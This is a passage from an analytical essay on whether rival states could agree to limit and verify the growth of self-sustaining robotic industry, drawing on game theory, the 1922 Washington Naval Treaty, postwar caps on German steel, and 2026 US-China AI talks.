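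It is harder to decide whether to refuse exports early when an industry is self-sustaining. Refusing to sell processors to a small seed industry gives the recipient a reason to build its own chip plant, but selling freely lets the industry stockpile processors and, if it doubles every year, grow 256-fold in eight years. Rationing is a compromise, since a steady supply limits growth while giving the recipient less reason to build an expensive chip plant. The American condition that ties China's purchases to half of American sales is a ration of this kind, but it can rise with American sales, so a fixed yearly number of processors would suit robots better.

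## Would rival states keep to limits, and could breaches be detected?

A government can refuse exports by itself, but that doesn't slow the industry at home. A limit on everyone's growth requires rival states to agree, and each has to believe the others are keeping to it.

Binder doubts that this kind of restraint could last. He argues that an automated economy could arise almost anywhere and that the profits would be enormous. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. He expects the temptation to persist, since any country that let the robots in could soon be much wealthier than those that refused, and he concludes that some country would accept them.

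A permanent, worldwide ban on self-sustaining robotic industry would be hard to sustain. If 20 countries could build such an industry and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of refraining for a decade, the chance that all of them would refrain is only 36 per cent. A limit on the pace of growth is easier to defend. If the rule let industry double every two years, a cheat that doubled every year would be four times as large as an honest rival after four years, compared with 16 times as large under a complete ban. It also matters which country goes ahead, because a small one would need many doublings to catch up, which gives larger states time to react.

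*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, gives a more general account of why restraint fails. The account requires several independent actors whose choices harm one another. Each must gain by breaking the rule whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone kept it, and enforcement must be difficult. Dasdan argues that AI meets these conditions more fully than nuclear weapons did, partly because its civilian and military uses are inseparable and outsiders can't verify limits. The paper's main evidence is that Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing weapons. But the two countries were at war, so their behaviour is a poor test of whether countries at peace can keep an agreement. Robotic industry also mixes civilian and military uses, but its mines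 and smelters are much harder to hide than software.

### A game for two states

Suppose two equal states agree to limit their industries to slow growth. Each can keep to the limit or break it. The table gives the value of each outcome in invented points a year, with the first state's result first.

| | Second state keeps | Second state breaks |
|---|---|---|
| First state keeps | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| First state breaks | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

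Each state gains two points by breaking the limit, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 by keeping it. Binder assumes incentives of roughly this kind, but several things could change them.

Fear of losing control of the machines could lead rival states to keep to a limit on growth. Suppose a state growing at full speed has a chance p of losing control of its industry, which would lower its payoff by 10 points. Breaking the limit is then worth 10p less, so once p exceeds 20 per cent each state prefers to keep to it, whatever the other does. But if a loss of control in one state would lower both states' payoffs by 10 points, and p is between 20 and about 28 per cent, each state keeps to the limit only if it expects the other to, because its own restraint no longer protects it from the other's machines.

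Detection also changes the calculation. Over ten years, keeping the limit is worth 60 points. If the second state discovers a breach after d years and then breaks the limit too, the cheat gets

8d + 2(10 − d),

which is more than 60 only if discovery takes longer than six years and eight months. But this assumes that the cheat's head start disappears on discovery. If both industries then double every year, the cheat stays ahead. If that lead makes the later years worth 5 points each instead of 2, discovery must come within three years and four months, and if it makes them worth 6, cheating pays however short the delay. The response therefore has to remove the lead, for example by cutting off imported processors until the cheat destroys its extra machines.

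A state considering cheating must also believe the threat. In this game, a state gets 0 points if it tolerates its rival's cheating and 2 if it breaks the limit too, so its threat to break the limit in return is easy to believe. A threat to bomb the rival's factories is less convincing if the attacker would lose 10 points from the war.

Finally, the two states could share their gains. Suppose each pays the other 3 points a year for as long as the other keeps to the limit. If both comply, the payments cancel out. A state that cheats alone stops receiving payments but still owes its partner, so it gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get by complying. A state that complies alone gets 3, which is better than the 2 it would get by cheating as well. Each state therefore does better by keeping to the limit, whatever the other does, provided that a cheating state still makes its payments. To guarantee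 this, a third country would probably have to hold the money or goods in advance.

### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States and Japan were building larger battleships, and Britain planned to do the same. In February 1922 the three countries signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. A separate cap on aircraft carriers set the same 5 : 5 : 3 ratio among the three largest navies as the cap on capital ships.

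Japan accepted a smaller naval share partly because the cap also shrank the American fleet. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised this. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew the smallest share Japan would accept. The final figures also came from bargaining over particular ships. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, while the Americans finished two similar ships and the British could build two.

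The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined a ship's size as its weight with crew and ammunition but without fuel, and listed the parts a navy had to remove from a discarded ship within six months. Each government had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement and how big the ship would be, but the treaty gave nobody a right to inspect.

The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each but did not limit their number. All five navies then built cruisers of about that size. The United States, Britain and Japan did not cap their cruiser totals until 1930, in a second treaty signed in London. A cap on humanoid robots might similarly encourage owners to build more robot arms and driverless carts.

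Some navies also cheated. In 1936 an Italian cruiser, the *Gorizia*, went into dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Cheating could matter more in a self-sustaining industry, because extra machines could build more machines, whereas the extra tonnage only gave Italy a slightly better cruiser.

Any member could end the treaty, from the end of 1936 onwards, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Many of its officers had always resented the ratio, and by then its government wanted equality with the United States and Britain, but both refused. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

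The Washington Naval Treaty's cap held for over a decade for the ships it covered, with almost no verification, because a battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. It failed when one member decided it would do better outside the treaty. The treaty capped ships but not shipyards, so it limited what the powers had built more than what they could build. The gap between the two would be much larger for an industry whose products can themselves make more products.

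### German steel, 1946

In March 1946 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which each occupied a zone of Germany after the Second World War, agreed to cap the country's industrial capacity. They limited steel production to 5.8 million tons a year and let Germany keep the capacity to make 7.5 million. It had made 19.2 million in 1936. TIME reported that the production limit was a compromise, reached after four months of debate, between a Soviet proposal of 3 million tons and a British one of 12 million.

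The planners also restricted machines that make other machines. They capped machine-tool production at 11.4 per cent of its 1938 level, and Germany was to stop making ball bearings once it could import enough and pay for them. This would have deliberately left German industry unable to make all its own parts.

With troops throughout Germany, the Allies could enforce the plan by removing surplus equipment. Anything above the authorised level was available as reparations, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1948). The western Allies also required a licence from their Military Security Board for any work that increased a steel plant's capacity. This is one of the few examples of governments licensing the growth of another country's industry.

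But the ceiling made Germany expensive to occupy. German History in Documents and Images' *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947) states that the American and British zones needed to import at least $1 billion of food, seed and fertiliser a year. Before the war, two thirds of their exports had been metals, machinery and chemicals, which the ceiling cut most sharply. To make up the difference, the unrestricted industries would have had to increase their exports by about 90 per cent.

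In August 1947 the Americans and British raised the ceiling on German steel production to 10.7 million tons for their two zones alone. France had asked for changes to the coal and coke arrangements, but the two governments would not delay the new plan until those talks finished, according to a communiqué reproduced by German History in Documents and Images. The new ceiling had little immediate effect because shortages were limiting production more than the law was. TIME's *The Road Back* reported that experts thought production would take until 1951 to reach the ceiling, even with luck.

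Rivalry with the Soviet Union then gave the western Allies a reason to want German industry. *The Petersberg Agreement* of November 1949, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, largely ended their dismantling of heavy industry. By 1951 they still capped steel output at 11.1 million tons, but could authorise more for western defence. The next year West Germany's steel came under the European Coal and Steel Community, whose rules also applied to France.

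The German plan failed because the countries enforcing it changed their minds, so it is strong evidence about the enforcers' motives but weak evidence about whether a capped country could cheat. A state with a large robotic industry might find it easier to cap a weaker one, since it could supply the goods the cap stopped the weaker state from making. The stronger state would still be tempted to relax the cap if it needed an ally.

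### What an outsider could see

Neither example shows whether outsiders could find a hidden robotic industry, because Britain's rivals could watch its shipyards and the Allies controlled the German factories. Without an occupying army, a verification system would have to combine several imperfect kinds of evidence.

Satellites are good at finding new sites. The best commercial ones can distinguish objects about 30 centimetres across, which is enough to see buildings, lorries, heaps of ore and power lines, and infrared sensors can show whether a furnace is hot. Satellites can't see an extra production line under an existing roof. If UBTECH ran its Liuzhou factory all night, satellite images might show more lorries, but not how many robots the factory made.

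A large hidden industry is easier to detect by its power use than a small one. American industry uses about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 114 gigawatts on average. A hidden network with 1 per cent of that industry's capacity would therefore need about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. One with 0.01 per cent would need only 11 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could explain. The larger network might pass as a data centre unless inspectors went inside. If it generated its own solar power to avoid the grid, its panels would cover roughly 100 square kilometres.

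Breaches are harder to detect from material flows early on. China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year, so an error of 1 per cent in its records would be 10 million tonnes. Ten thousand 70-kilogram robots weigh 700 tonnes. Even counting the factories and machine tools needed to make them, a young industry could use less steel than that error. Specialised materials such as magnets give a clearer signal, if inspectors can track their many other buyers.

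Investigators can compare the trade records of exporting and importing countries. If Japan records sending 5,000 precision gears to a country that reports receiving 3,000, they can look for the other 2,000. But an industry leaves fewer of these records as its closure rises, so they are least useful for monitoring the industries that can grow most independently.

Inspectors can see what the other methods miss. Under a 1987 treaty that banned some missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years checking what left a Soviet factory at Votkinsk. The factory made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the inspectors used an imaging machine to look inside the containers. Checking at the gate would work badly for a self-sustaining industry, because the robots that matter most might never leave. Inspectors would need access to the factory floor, where they could also learn trade secrets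 and choose targets for a future war. The Soviet Union raised much the same fear when it objected to the Baruch Plan.

Inspectors could find breaches without visiting every site. Suppose a country declares 10,000 sites, ten of which are breaking the limit, and inspectors visit a random 500 each year. Their chance of visiting at least one of the ten is 40 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent over five years. This works only for declared sites, and only if inspectors recognise a breach when they see one.

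The hardest thing to verify is what machines are used for. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then hid a weapons programme in Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian medical work. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Robotic industry presents a similar problem, because the same machine tool can make robot joints and drone motor mounts on the same day. A limit on total capacity avoids part of this problem, because inspectors count every machine, whatever it makes. They still couldn't tell how quickly a state might switch its permitted machines from making washing machines to making weapons.

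### How much warning there would be

A hidden plant becomes more visible as it grows, so the useful question is how much time remains when somebody notices it. If it has a fraction f of declared capacity, doubles every T years and declared capacity stands still, it catches up after

T log₂(1/f)

years. This is the same calculation as for a leaked seed, but the clock now starts at discovery. A plant found at 1 per cent of declared capacity has about 6.6 doublings to go. That is 6.6 years if it doubles every year and 6.6 months if it doubles every month.

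Governments need some of that time to confirm the discovery, agree on a response and carry it out. The table assumes this takes a year.

| Size at discovery, as a share of declared capacity | Time to spare, doubling every year | Time to spare, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.3 years | None: 8.7 months too late |
| 1 per cent | 5.6 years | None: 5.4 months too late |
| 0.1 per cent | 9 years | None: 2 months too late |
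| 0.01 per cent | 12.3 years | 1.3 months |

Sensors that can detect plants half as large give inspectors only one more doubling time, which is a year in the first case and a month in the second. To leave a full year for the response when the plant doubles monthly, inspectors would have to find it at one part in 4,096. A faster response helps equally in both cases, so agreeing in advance on what to do about a breach could help more than adding another satellite.

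The formula underestimates the catch-up time if declared industry also grows. If declared industry grows by 20 per cent a year, a hidden plant that starts at 1 per cent of its size and doubles yearly needs about nine years to catch up. The other states could also lift their own limit once they discovered the breach. If their industry then doubled as fast as the hidden plant, the plant would never catch up, but whatever safety the limit provided would be lost.

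The formula is too optimistic in another way, because a hidden industry, like a leaked seed, could become dangerous before it catches up. Once it has caught up, its advantage may also grow quickly. Forethought's podcast suggests that twice a rival's GDP could bring the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. If that is right, an industry that had just caught up would need only one more doubling to reach that level.

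Verification looks feasible for a large network if the industry takes a year or more to double, provided that inspectors can enter suspicious sites. If the industry doubled every month, verification would fail unless the limit stopped growth long before it reached that speed.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China would be the most important members of any such agreement. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed it in their trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After President Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).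 "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry described both a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

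Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, reporting that Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two countries still disagree about AI chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

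None of these published agendas includes robots or industrial capacity. The military understanding concerns who decides to use force, and it would not limit how many automated weapons factories either country could build. The trade talks cover tariffs and farm goods, not how much either country may produce.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the dialogue to produce a way of reporting incidents, not a general agreement on governing AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A channel for robotic industry would need similar groundwork, starting with national records of how many robots are at work and how many of them make other robots. The two governments could then notify each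 other of the location, size and starting date of each large automated plant, much as the five navies did with new warships in 1922. This would not limit either side's growth, but it would give each a declared figure to compare with any hidden capacity it found.
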